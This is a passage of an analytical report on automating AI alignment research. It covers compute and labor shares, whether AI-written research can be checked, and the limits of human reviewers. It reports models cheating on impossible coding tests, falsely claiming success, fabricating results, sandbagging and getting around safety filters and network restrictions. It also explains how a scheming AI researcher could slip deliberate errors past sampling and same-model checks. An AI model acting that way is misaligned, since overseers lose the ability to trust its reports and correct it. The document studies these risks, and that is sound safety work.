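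Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Varying AI labor instead of human labor would be cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' estimates would have to be very accurate, because with equal weights on labor and compute, doubling labor raises research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2. An experiment with ten or a hundred times the labor would be much more informative.

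Ordinary company records are hard to interpret for the same purpose. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that in August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Agents may have let each person run more experiments with the same chips, but the supply of compute also grew, which could also explain the increase.

### Why alignment may need less compute

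None of these estimates separates alignment from capabilities. Greenblatt gave two reasons to think extra labor would help alignment more than capabilities. Safety research currently seems to be more limited by labor than capabilities research is. AI systems could also, in principle, solve a large part of alignment through theory, without any compute for experiments, whereas purely theoretical capabilities research seems harder.

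A commenter in the same discussion agreed that much current safety research uses little compute and could not think of any safety experiment close to the scale of training a frontier model. If so, the increase in labor could help safety more than capabilities even if most of a company's resources went to capabilities. Anthropic's figures for July 2026 are consistent with this, since safety's share of the compute for AI-driven R&D was about twice its share of all R&D compute.

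The weight on compute in the formula gives a rough idea of how large the advantage could be. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its spending efficiently, each input's share of the cost equals its effect on output. OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 gives compute a share of 59 percent, which can stand in for capabilities research. At that share, 1 percent more compute raises research effort by 0.59 percent. Suppose compute is only 10 percent of the cost of alignment research.

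If labor grows 100-fold in both fields, with compute fixed and σ at 0.5, capabilities effort rises 1.7-fold and alignment effort 9.2-fold, so the amount of alignment work per unit of capabilities work rises 5.4-fold. If only total effort matters, a 1 percent share of labor and compute would then do as much for alignment during each capability step as a 5.4 percent share did before. With σ at 2.58, capabilities effort rises 27-fold and alignment effort 85-fold, so the ratio rises 3.2-fold. A difference in compute needs between the two fields could therefore matter about as much as the difference between a 1 percent and a 5 percent share.

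The 10 percent figure is invented, however, and Greenblatt's first reason describes a field with few researchers. Alignment could be short of labor today but short of compute once it has 100 times as much labor. In the example with σ at 0.5, the first 100-fold increase in labor raises alignment effort 9.2-fold. More labor can never raise it more than tenfold in total, so a further 100-fold increase would add less than 10 percent.

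His second reason has a different weakness, because theory needs the fewest chips but is also the part of alignment that Cotton-Barratt expects to be harder to automate. For some time, most of the labor AI systems can supply may be suited to experiments.

### What different kinds of alignment work need

Theory uses compute only to run the AI researchers. Chan and colleagues take 500,000 tokens as the equivalent of a researcher's eight-hour day, based on how much models write when they attempt AI research tasks of up to that length. This is about a sixth of the rate in the 2023 calculation, and they allow for it being ten times too high or too low. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of output from its flagship model GPT‑5.6 Sol in July 2026, so a day of theory would cost about $15, plus the cost of the text the model reads. OpenAI's heaviest users spend more than 450 times as much, so a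 day's research may cost much more.

Behavioral tests, such as measuring how often a model lies, also take fairly little compute. Before releasing GPT‑5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips on automated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. That equals 80 A100s running for a year, and would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour. The hypothetical developer in the 2023 calculation could have run all of these tests in 13 minutes. The tests concerned misuse, but tests for deception can work in much the same way.

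Fine-tuning studies train an existing model a little further, as in the deception experiment that Chen and colleagues describe. The compute required depends mostly on the size of the model and the number of tokens in the extra training. If a model was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens and a study trains it on 100 million more, the study uses about one hundred-thousandth as much compute as the original training. A researcher could compare a hundred versions with about a thousandth of the original compute. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate many attempts before it can learn from them.

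Interpretability research can take far more compute. One common method trains a second network on records of a model's internal activity to find features, patterns that each correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular city or a type of error in code. In 2024, an Anthropic team that had used this method on the model Claude 3 Sonnet wrote that it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. The team expected that finding them all would take much more compute than training the model had.

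This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that alignment needs little compute, but it applies to one method as it stood in 2024. The team did not know how many features there were and questioned whether finding them all was the right goal. A developer who wants to know whether a model is scheming may need only the features involved in deception, but an incomplete search might miss them.

Testing interventions during a model's main training can take just as much compute. Suppose a researcher thinks that removing stories about deceptive AI from the training data would make scheming less likely. To test this directly, she has to train one model with the stories and one without. With a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, each run takes a hundredth of the compute of a full-sized one. But small models may be unable to scheme, in which case she would learn nothing from the small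 runs, and training a full-sized variant takes as much compute as training the company's product.

If final training runs take 10 percent of a company's R&D compute, as Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, an alignment budget of 5 percent could repeat half of them, with nothing left for other work. A 1 percent budget could repeat a tenth of them, which might not be enough to train one variant of the largest model.

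Anthropic has argued that it needs to build frontier systems to do safety research on them. A critic of Greenblatt's argument pointed out that this conflicts with the hope of solving alignment through theory. The critic thought that if Anthropic is right, alignment experiments will need more and more compute as models grow, and alignment will lose its supposed advantage.

That conclusion is too strong, because studying a frontier model takes much less compute than training one. Once capabilities researchers have trained the model, alignment researchers can test, examine and fine-tune it with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. They lose this advantage only if the important problems have to be fixed during the main training and do not appear in smaller models, which could well be true of scheming.

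If it is, alignment could be the field that needs more compute. Suppose compute is 90 percent of the cost of alignment research and 59 percent of the cost of capabilities research, and labor again rises 100-fold in both. With σ at 0.5, the amount of alignment work done per unit of capabilities work falls by a third. With σ at 2.58, it falls by 83 percent, because capabilities researchers can replace compute with labor on a large scale, while alignment researchers have much less use for the added labor.

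### Dividing a 5 percent budget

A company that gives alignment 5 percent of its compute still has to divide that share between AI researchers and their experiments, and there is little guidance on how. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor, but leaves to later work how compute is divided among all its uses in research.

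Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, if running expert-level systems takes no more compute than running today's. Five percent of that compute would support 1 million.

Suppose a typical alignment experiment fine-tunes a model of the same size on 10 million tokens, then has it write 20 million tokens in tests. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as producing one, so the experiment uses as much compute as writing 50 million tokens, or 100 researcher-days. The whole compute budget would be enough for 10,000 of these experiments a day, but that would leave none for the automated researchers who design them.

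The last two columns of the table show how much research effort each division yields compared with an even split, which is assumed to be best.

| Share of the budget for AI researchers | AI researchers | Experiments per day | Research effort if σ is 0.5 | If σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 99% | 990,000 | 100 | 4% | 60% |
| 90% | 900,000 | 1,000 | 36% | 80% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 100% |
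| 10% | 100,000 | 9,000 | 36% | 80% |

A company that counted only its AI researchers would prefer the first row, which has a million, twice as many as the even split. If labor and compute are complements, those million researchers achieve nothing on problems that need experiments, and the even split achieves almost three times as much as the 90 percent row, despite having 400,000 fewer researchers. If labor and compute are substitutes, a badly chosen split wastes at most half the budget.

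Even the best split leaves researchers short of experiments. Half a million researchers sharing 5,000 experiments a day get one each every 100 days. If experiments are 100 times as large, the company can run only 50 a day, and each researcher gets one every 27 years. To run one every ten days, researchers would have to work in groups of 1,000, and a group that large would probably have trouble finding useful work for all its members between experiments.

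Theory is the exception because it needs no experiments, so a shortage of experimental compute would not slow it down. A hundred thousand AI researchers doing only theory would use a tenth of the 5 percent alignment budget. They would use half of a 1 percent budget, leaving enough compute for 1,000 small experiments a day or ten of the larger ones.

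## Whether the results can be checked

A hundred thousand AI researchers working on theory would need few chips, but someone would still have to determine which of their theories were right. The most serious objection to relying on a small share of AI labor is that it may produce many convincing but wrong answers. A developer misled by them may release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe, whereas a developer with too few results at least knows that alignment is unfinished.

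Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop this objection in detail. They argue that automated alignment research could fail through mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice. They set aside sabotage by the AI systems doing the research, and cases where nobody finds a way to align the next system and the developer knows it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument starts from Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear tests of success, and experts agree on whether an answer is correct. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no clear tests, and reasonable experts can disagree about whether someone did them well.

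Fuzzy tasks cause little trouble when people judge them well. Nobody can write down an exact rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but people almost always get it right, so developers can train an AI system on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment on it is systematically wrong. Training a system to win approval on such tasks teaches it to repeat its judges' errors. Bowkis and colleagues consider most writing easier to supervise, so they don't accept AI's skill at writing as evidence that its judgment will be good on hard research questions.

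Human scientists have often judged such questions badly. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists recovered because they kept finding their mistakes through experiments. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, correct their mistakes less reliably.

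Alignment researchers cannot run the most important experiment, which is to give a powerful system a real chance to cause serious harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and studies of weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Then they have to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. If they judge wrongly, they may discover the mistake only after the system is in use.

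Even tasks that look well defined require judgment. An AI agent that searches another model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret what the model did and which findings to report. Early on, people would set the targets and make the largest judgments. Later, AI systems would invent new measures and whole lines of research, and people would review the results, much as a funding body reviews the work it has funded. A flaw in an AI-invented measure would affect every later result that relies on that measure.

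### The overall safety assessment

This research has to end in a decision about whether to use the next AI system. Bowkis and colleagues call the basis for that decision an overall safety assessment, meaning a judgment of how likely the system is to be safe, given all the evidence. In their version, it estimates the probability that the system is not scheming. It could be a structured argument, a risk report or one person's opinion.

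A good assessment has to show that the risk is low, and its probabilities have to be calibrated. If a developer assigned a 2 percent risk of scheming to each of many systems, about 2 percent of them should turn out to be scheming. No developer can check this by experience, because it will build only a few systems of this kind and one bad failure could prevent any further attempts.

Calibration matters more when each generation of AI systems helps to assess the next. Suppose a developer goes through ten generations and estimates a 2 percent risk that each one is scheming. If that estimate is right and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one generation is scheming is 18 percent. If the true risk is 10 percent each time, the chance is 65 percent, but the developer's assessments would still report 2 percent. The assessments would probably also get worse after the first scheming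 generation, since a scheming system would be helping to write them.

For this reason, if the next system will do alignment research itself, the developer has to assess both its motives and whether anyone will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the system after it.

An assessment can be wrong because a result it relies on is false. It can also be wrong when every result is correct, if whoever combines them misjudges how much they depend on one another.

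### Evidence of errors in single results

AI systems already produce convincing but false mathematical proofs, describe unfinished work as finished, and exploit flaws in the tests meant to measure their success. Bowkis and colleagues think this gets worse as tasks get harder, and cite two figures from tests in which success was impossible.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's testing and safety, includes how often models tried to cheat the tests on coding tasks they could not honestly complete. By default, Opus 4.7 did so 45 percent of the time, as did the earlier Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With an added instruction against cheating, the rate fell to 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7, 25 percent for Opus 4.5 and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the table. Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus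 4.7* gives the same figures for these three models and 20 percent for Mythos with the instruction.

These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a test with 40 attempts per model. If there were only 40, Opus 4.7 cheated 18 times by default and 5 times with the instruction. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true default rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent.

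The other figure comes from the system card that OpenAI released with GPT‑5.5, also in April 2026. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for scheming, gave a nearly final version of the model an impossible programming task. GPT‑5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT‑5.4 and 10 percent for GPT‑5.3 Codex. On Apollo's other tests for covert behavior, GPT‑5.5 did nothing deceptive.

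Both tests show that models often claim a false success instead of reporting failure. They don't show that people would miss the deception, because the testers knew in advance that any claim of success was false. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But alignment research will probably include questions that nobody can answer with the methods available, and a reviewer won't know in advance that any claim to have answered them is false. The instruction against cheating is only a partial remedy, because it works by naming misconduct that developers already know about.

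The evidence from later models is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any of its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported. But it also tended to reason about how its work would be graded, although this seemed to have only a modest effect on its behavior. Anthropic lists five examples in which the model fell short of human researchers. It classes two as fabrication, three as ignoring a correction and two as skipping an easy check, with some examples in more than one category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently while unsure.

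Serious misconduct is much rarer in ordinary work than in impossible tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25 percent of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's examples of such behavior include making up research results. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT‑5.6 goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT‑5.5 did. At 0.25 percent, a million tasks would produce 2,500 incidents, of which invented results are presumably a small part. But the figure includes only incidents that OpenAI's methods could detect, and coding is among the easiest work to check.

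### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers also make mistakes, so the case against automation depends on whether AI systems' mistakes would be harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think they would be.

One obstacle to checking the results is called optimization pressure. Developers train AI researchers to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an untrained system makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training eliminates exactly those 80, the work is much better, but reviewers catch none of the 20 errors that remain. A developer that relies on its reviewers' past catch rate may conclude that the work is nearly perfect because they find no errors.

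AI systems also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human reviewer could easily spot that mistake. But models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model may recognize a test from details that no reviewer would examine.

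Copies of a model share blind spots. Even different models may make correlated errors if they learned from similar data in similar ways.

Connections between results become harder to trace as the volume of research grows. Twenty results form 190 pairs, but 2,000 form almost two million. Checking every pair would still not be enough, because three or more results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are. Reviewers with this much work may also hurry and miss more.

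A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. The arguments could use concepts that humans do not have, or rules of thumb that an AI system learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer could then test the conclusion in easy cases but could not check the reasoning.

Optimization pressure seems the most important of these reasons in the near future, because it follows from how developers already train their models. Reviewers can learn to recognize strange mistakes after seeing a few, and arguments beyond human understanding matter mostly for later systems. AI labor makes some kinds of checking much easier. A developer could have agents repeat every experiment from scratch, which human scientists rarely have time to do. This would expose many coding errors and lucky results, but not a false assumption shared by the original agents and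 those repeating their work.

### What happens when checks share a blind spot

Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which AI systems write ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk of scheming looks very small. But all ten may assume the same theory of AI behavior, such as the idea that an assistant acts out a humanlike character learned in training, and if that theory is wrong, all ten can fail together.

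Suppose a new system has a dangerous fault, and each of ten checks has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the fault lies in a blind spot that every check shares. The chance that all of them miss it is:

**chance that every check misses = b + (1 − b) × qⁿ**

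Here b is the chance of a shared blind spot, q is the chance that a check misses a fault outside it, and n is the number of checks. To keep the comparison fair, q is about 16 percent in the table, so that a single check still misses 20 percent of all faults.

| Number of checks | Chance that all miss the fault if they are independent | With a 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
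| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5% |

After three checks, more checks of the same kind barely reduce the risk, which would still be 5 percent after a million. Someone who tested each check separately would find the same 20 percent miss rate in both columns and could not tell which column was correct.

The safety assessment would change just as much. Suppose a developer starts with Greenblatt's 40 percent chance that the new system is scheming, runs ten checks that never raise false alarms, and finds nothing. If the checks are independent, the remaining chance of scheming is about one in 15 million. If they have the shared blind spot, it is about 3 percent. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly half a million, even though each result was accurate.

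AI labor can reduce this risk if the developer uses it to find different kinds of checks. Suppose one group of checks tests the model's behavior and another examines its internals, and each group has a 5 percent chance of a blind spot that makes all its checks miss the fault. If the blind spots are independent, the chance that both groups miss the fault for this reason is 0.25 percent, whereas adding more behavioral checks alone could not bring it below 5 percent. But the developer has to know that the blind spots are independent, which is another fuzzy judgment.

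Developers can also look for blind spots by training models to misbehave in known ways and seeing whether any pass every check. If the checks caught every one of 59 such models, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the chance of a shared blind spot was below 5 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the checks would have to catch about 300 out of 300. This works only if real faults resemble the planted ones, and the most worrying blind spots are those that nobody thought of.

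The connections between results can also change from one system to the next. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at once. Specialists in safety assessment already use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which help with connections that people know about.

A developer could rely on a few key papers instead, which would leave fewer connections to understand. But if an AI system chooses the papers, the assessment depends on that system's judgment about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents write a few new papers that capture what they learned from the whole collection. A separate agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones, and its score would show how much had been lost. People could then check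 far fewer papers, although a false assumption shared by the old papers could pass into the new ones.

### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

Leike's case for automating alignment research assumes that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Many tasks are clearly easier to check than to do. A person can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two without being able to solve it, and a mathematician may need only a week to follow a proof that took someone else years to find. If alignment research is like this, people can safely use AI researchers that are better than themselves.

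The view depends on a reviewer being able to recognize a good answer without the understanding needed to produce it. This is possible on crisp tasks because they come with a test. On a fuzzy task, the reviewer may need most of that understanding. Suppose an AI researcher argues that a training method will keep working on much smarter systems, and the argument rests on one false assumption about how those systems learn. Spotting that assumption may take as much insight as designing a better method. Reviewing can even be harder in one respect, because a researcher needs only one argument that works, while a reviewer who approves it has to rule out every serious flaw.

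Carlsmith partly supports Leike. Anyone who thinks that people could solve alignment by themselves must also think that they could recognize a solution if one of them found it. The automated researchers he has in mind are about as good as top human experts, so judging their work should be much easier than judging a superintelligence's.

Reviewers of human research rarely judge the text alone. They usually have good reason to believe that their colleague was trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a long and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, but a superintelligence could. So the same paper can be weaker evidence when an AI system wrote it, even if the reviewer reads it just as carefully. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it is unclear whose approval should count.

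AI systems could help people evaluate research, an approach called scalable oversight. One method breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. Another has two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person decides who is right. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far such methods can go. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could judge new research in string theory, however cleverly someone divided the task, and physicists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory.

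Bowkis and colleagues see two further problems. First, some of the smaller judgments will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next system, and existing methods depend on one person being able to get each of them right. Second, these methods lack a good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected. Debate suits a chain of deductions because the judge can examine the one disputed step, but a safety assessment weighs many uncertain pieces of evidence at once, and its error may not be in any single piece.

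Dividing up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues report that there has been minimal progress on training AI systems to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, citing a 2025 post by Leike himself.

### Automating the checkable work first

Carlsmith's reply does not require every kind of research to be easy to evaluate. He sorts research by how people can check it. In some work, researchers only have to see whether a number has gone up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they run experiments, compare predictions with results and use mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates, all fields where disagreements last a long time.

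The distinction between these kinds of work depends on whether the results can be checked, not on how difficult the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

He thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers have trained models to hide their goals and tested whether auditors could find those goals. In some ways these researchers are better placed than biologists, because they can inspect every part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. He proposes automating this work first, then doing an enormous amount of it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research.

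Some of these experiments would test scalable oversight. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could also write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and test whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed. Other experiments would test generalization, or how training on one task affects behavior on another. A developer could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it does honest work on harder ones people can still check. Success would give some reason to trust the model on problems people can't check.

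The plan assumes that what researchers learn on checkable questions will hold for uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure this directly, since that would require a way to evaluate the uncheckable questions. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If those tests do not measure honesty reliably, the model may learn to reproduce their flaws, and its predictions will still score well.

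Carlsmith also assumes that developers can build trustworthy automated researchers without much new conceptual work, or that humans can do most of the conceptual work needed. He is cautiously optimistic about this, but accepts that even a safety argument for those first researchers is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He expects the path to safe superintelligence to require more conceptual research, some of which nobody will be able to test before relying on it.

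Bowkis and colleagues recommend many of the same experiments as Carlsmith, including tests in which non-experts use AI help on questions that experts can answer. They disagree mainly about how much confidence a good result should give. Carlsmith's plan also aims for something nearer, a trustworthy researcher at the level of top human experts, while Bowkis and colleagues ask whether a developer could continue generation by generation to superintelligence. Experiments could plausibly be enough to reach the nearer goal even if they could not support a reliable safety assessment of every later system.

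### Why capabilities research is easier to check

Even if these replies are partly right, alignment may fall behind because capabilities researchers get better feedback, as Greenblatt argued. A benchmark score usually shows them whether a method worked, while alignment researchers want to know how a system will behave when it has real power and no one is grading it. A mistake in capabilities research usually results in a failed training run and the company tries again, but Carlsmith points out that there might be no second chance after a mistake in the argument for a system's safety.

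The difference may shrink, because capabilities research also needs good judgment on fuzzy tasks, as Shah replied to Greenblatt. AI systems that flatter their supervisors or cheat on tests slow capabilities research too. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve evaluation, since they want AI to design products and find cures for diseases.

Carlsmith worries that the improvement may come too late. Developers could automate capabilities research first and turn to fields such as biology only after most of takeoff is over. Good judgment on fuzzy tasks might also require much more capable systems, which are more likely to scheme.

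Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gives 5 percent of its research labor to alignment and the rest to capabilities, and uses only results it can check. If it can check 90 percent of its capabilities results but only 20 percent of its alignment results, its usable alignment work equals about 1.2 percent of its usable capabilities work. If it could check everything, the figure would be 5.3 percent. To restore that ratio, the developer would have to give alignment about 19 percent of its research labor.

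A larger share of research labor is enough only if more checkable work can replace the work that nobody can check. If making the next system safe depends on a conceptual question whose answers people cannot judge, no share will give the developer an answer it has good reason to trust. The developer could use the unchecked answers anyway, which would keep the alignment share nominally at 5 percent and hide the risk.

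### If the AI researchers are scheming

A scheming AI researcher would make most of these problems worse, because its errors would be deliberate. A reviewer who is good at finding accidental bugs in a colleague's code may miss one that the colleague has hidden. Carlsmith notes that scientists' good record of judging one another's work comes from fields that have faced little deliberate sabotage.

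Random inspection is better at finding honest errors than a single deliberate one. Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 results and people inspect 500 of them. If 2 percent contain honest errors that inspectors can recognize, the inspectors will find about ten and can estimate how many remain. If a scheming system has put a single error in the result that matters most, the sample has only a 5 percent chance of including it. Checks by other copies of the same system add little protection, since the copies probably share its goals. The chance that they all fail to report the same error is at least as high as the chance that the system is scheming and its copies cooperate.

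A scheming AI could also hold back good work, which is called sandbagging, and even careful evaluation of its results would not reveal this. The labor could therefore be worth far less than one would expect from the number of researcher-years, even if every result the developer accepts is sound.

Tests and monitoring in 2026 found little direct evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo reported in OpenAI's system card that GPT‑5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of delayed subversion. But on one test that gave the model a reason to score badly, 52 percent of samples contained clear signs that it suspected an evaluation, so it may have behaved well because it thought it was being tested. The model also beat the human baseline on every hard sabotage task for which Apollo had one. Anthropic found no sandbagging or evasion of oversight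 when it monitored the internal use of Opus 5, although it caught rare attempts to get around safety filters and network restrictions to finish a user's task.

Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems capable of expert alignment research may not be schemers, and that if they are, developers may be able to detect or prevent the scheming. As a last resort, a developer could try to get useful research from systems it suspects of scheming, while checking the work strictly and giving them no opportunity to do harm. He calls this frightening and would accept it only for a short time, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more hopeful about getting experimental research this way than conceptual research, because people can check experiments without trusting whoever ran them. Such a developer could have plenty of usable labor for experiments but almost none for the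 judgments in its overall safety assessment.

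## Human attention and research judgment

Even if a careful reader could catch every serious error in an AI system's research, someone would still have to read it. People would also have to decide which results to act on and what the AI systems should study next. All of this takes human time, which does not grow with the number of AI systems doing research.

### How much people could read

In the 2025 estimate of labor after handoff, AI systems supply 3 million researcher-years a year, so a 1 percent share for alignment would be 30,000. If each half researcher-year yields one report, that share would produce 60,000 reports a year. If the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety did nothing but read, and each finished one report a week for 50 weeks, they would read 30,000 reports, or half. A 20 percent share would produce 1.2 million reports, forty times as many as they could read.

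| Alignment share | Reports per year | Fraction that 600 people could read | Readers needed to cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,000 | all | 120 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 50% | 1,200 |
| 5% | 300,000 | 10% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 1,200,000 | 2.5% | 24,000 |

The 600 readers can cover 15,000 researcher-years of AI work a year, or 0.5 percent of the total supply. If the developer uses only work that someone has read, raising the alignment share above 0.5 percent adds nothing. But 15,000 researcher-years is six times all the alignment work humans have done, so AI labor could exceed past effort within months even if people read all of it. Keeping pace after handoff is much harder. Greenblatt guessed that safety would then require 2 million researcher-years of work, which the 600 readers would need 133 years to read.

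The result depends heavily on how long a report takes to read. If AI systems wrote clearly and answered readers' questions, a day per report might be enough, and 600 people could cover a 2.5 percent share. If checking a report properly took a month, they could cover only about 0.1 percent.

Human readers could keep up if alignment got very little labor. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that giving alignment so little labor is the most likely way for AI companies' safety plans to fail. In her example, a company has the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people, but only 100 of them work on safety. At that share, 0.1 percent, the 600 readers would finish the year's reports in ten weeks.

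People also spend time helping AI agents before there is a report to read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that the company's agents completed successfully. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of them. Half a researcher-year is about 125 working days. If each day's work were one such task, and half the tasks needed one intervention of an assumed ten minutes, each report would take about ten hours of human help. For 60,000 reports, that is full-time work for about 310 people, not counting the time spent reading them.

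Agents will probably need less human help, since OpenAI's agents succeeded more often on tasks of most lengths in July than in January. But people would also supervise far more work. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor. In the example with a 1 percent share, there are 50 researcher-years of AI work for each person.

### What happened when code outgrew its reviewers

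Software companies already have a version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

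The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

Individual reviewers did about as much careful work as they had previously. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number that received a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

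The company's code did not obviously get worse. Developers merged nearly the same proportion of pull requests, and the proportion that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Either human review had not been catching much, or the harm had not yet appeared. He and his colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain later.

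Code review has also declined elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI for open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

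Research is harder to review than code in some ways and easier in others. The median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines, which a colleague can read in minutes, and if the reviewer misses a bug, automated tests or customer complaints may still reveal it. A report on half a year of alignment research takes much longer to judge, and a mistake the reviewer misses is less likely to be found later.

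On the other hand, a company depends on all the code it merges, but it can ignore a research report and lose only the labor that went into it. Reviewers therefore need to read only the reports they intend to rely on. If they rely on one in fifty, a 1 percent share leaves 1,200 reports a year to read, and the 600 readers could spend 25 person-weeks on each. Even a 20 percent share would leave only 24,000, which the same readers could review at the original pace. The limit would then be how well someone can pick the right one in fifty.

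### Choosing what to work on

Picking reports is part of what Bowkis and colleagues call steering a body of research, which also includes judging whether each line of work deserves more effort and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They count steering among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

Steering is hard to assess because a research leader sees the results of the directions she chose but not what the others would have produced. Whether a large bet succeeds depends partly on luck, and she makes too few of them for the luck to average out. Gaps in the research are even harder to notice because an experiment that was never run leaves no results.

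In some fields, abundant labor reduces the need to choose research directions well. With 30,000 researcher-years, a developer could put 100 into each of 300 directions and drop the ones that fail. But this works only if early results show which directions are failing. Conceptual alignment work can lack such results, because a mistaken approach can keep producing interesting papers for years.

OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That fraction is a poor measure of influence, because a decision that redirects a hundred researchers can fit in one sentence. The company plans to delegate more of these decisions to AI. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028 could set its own research questions.

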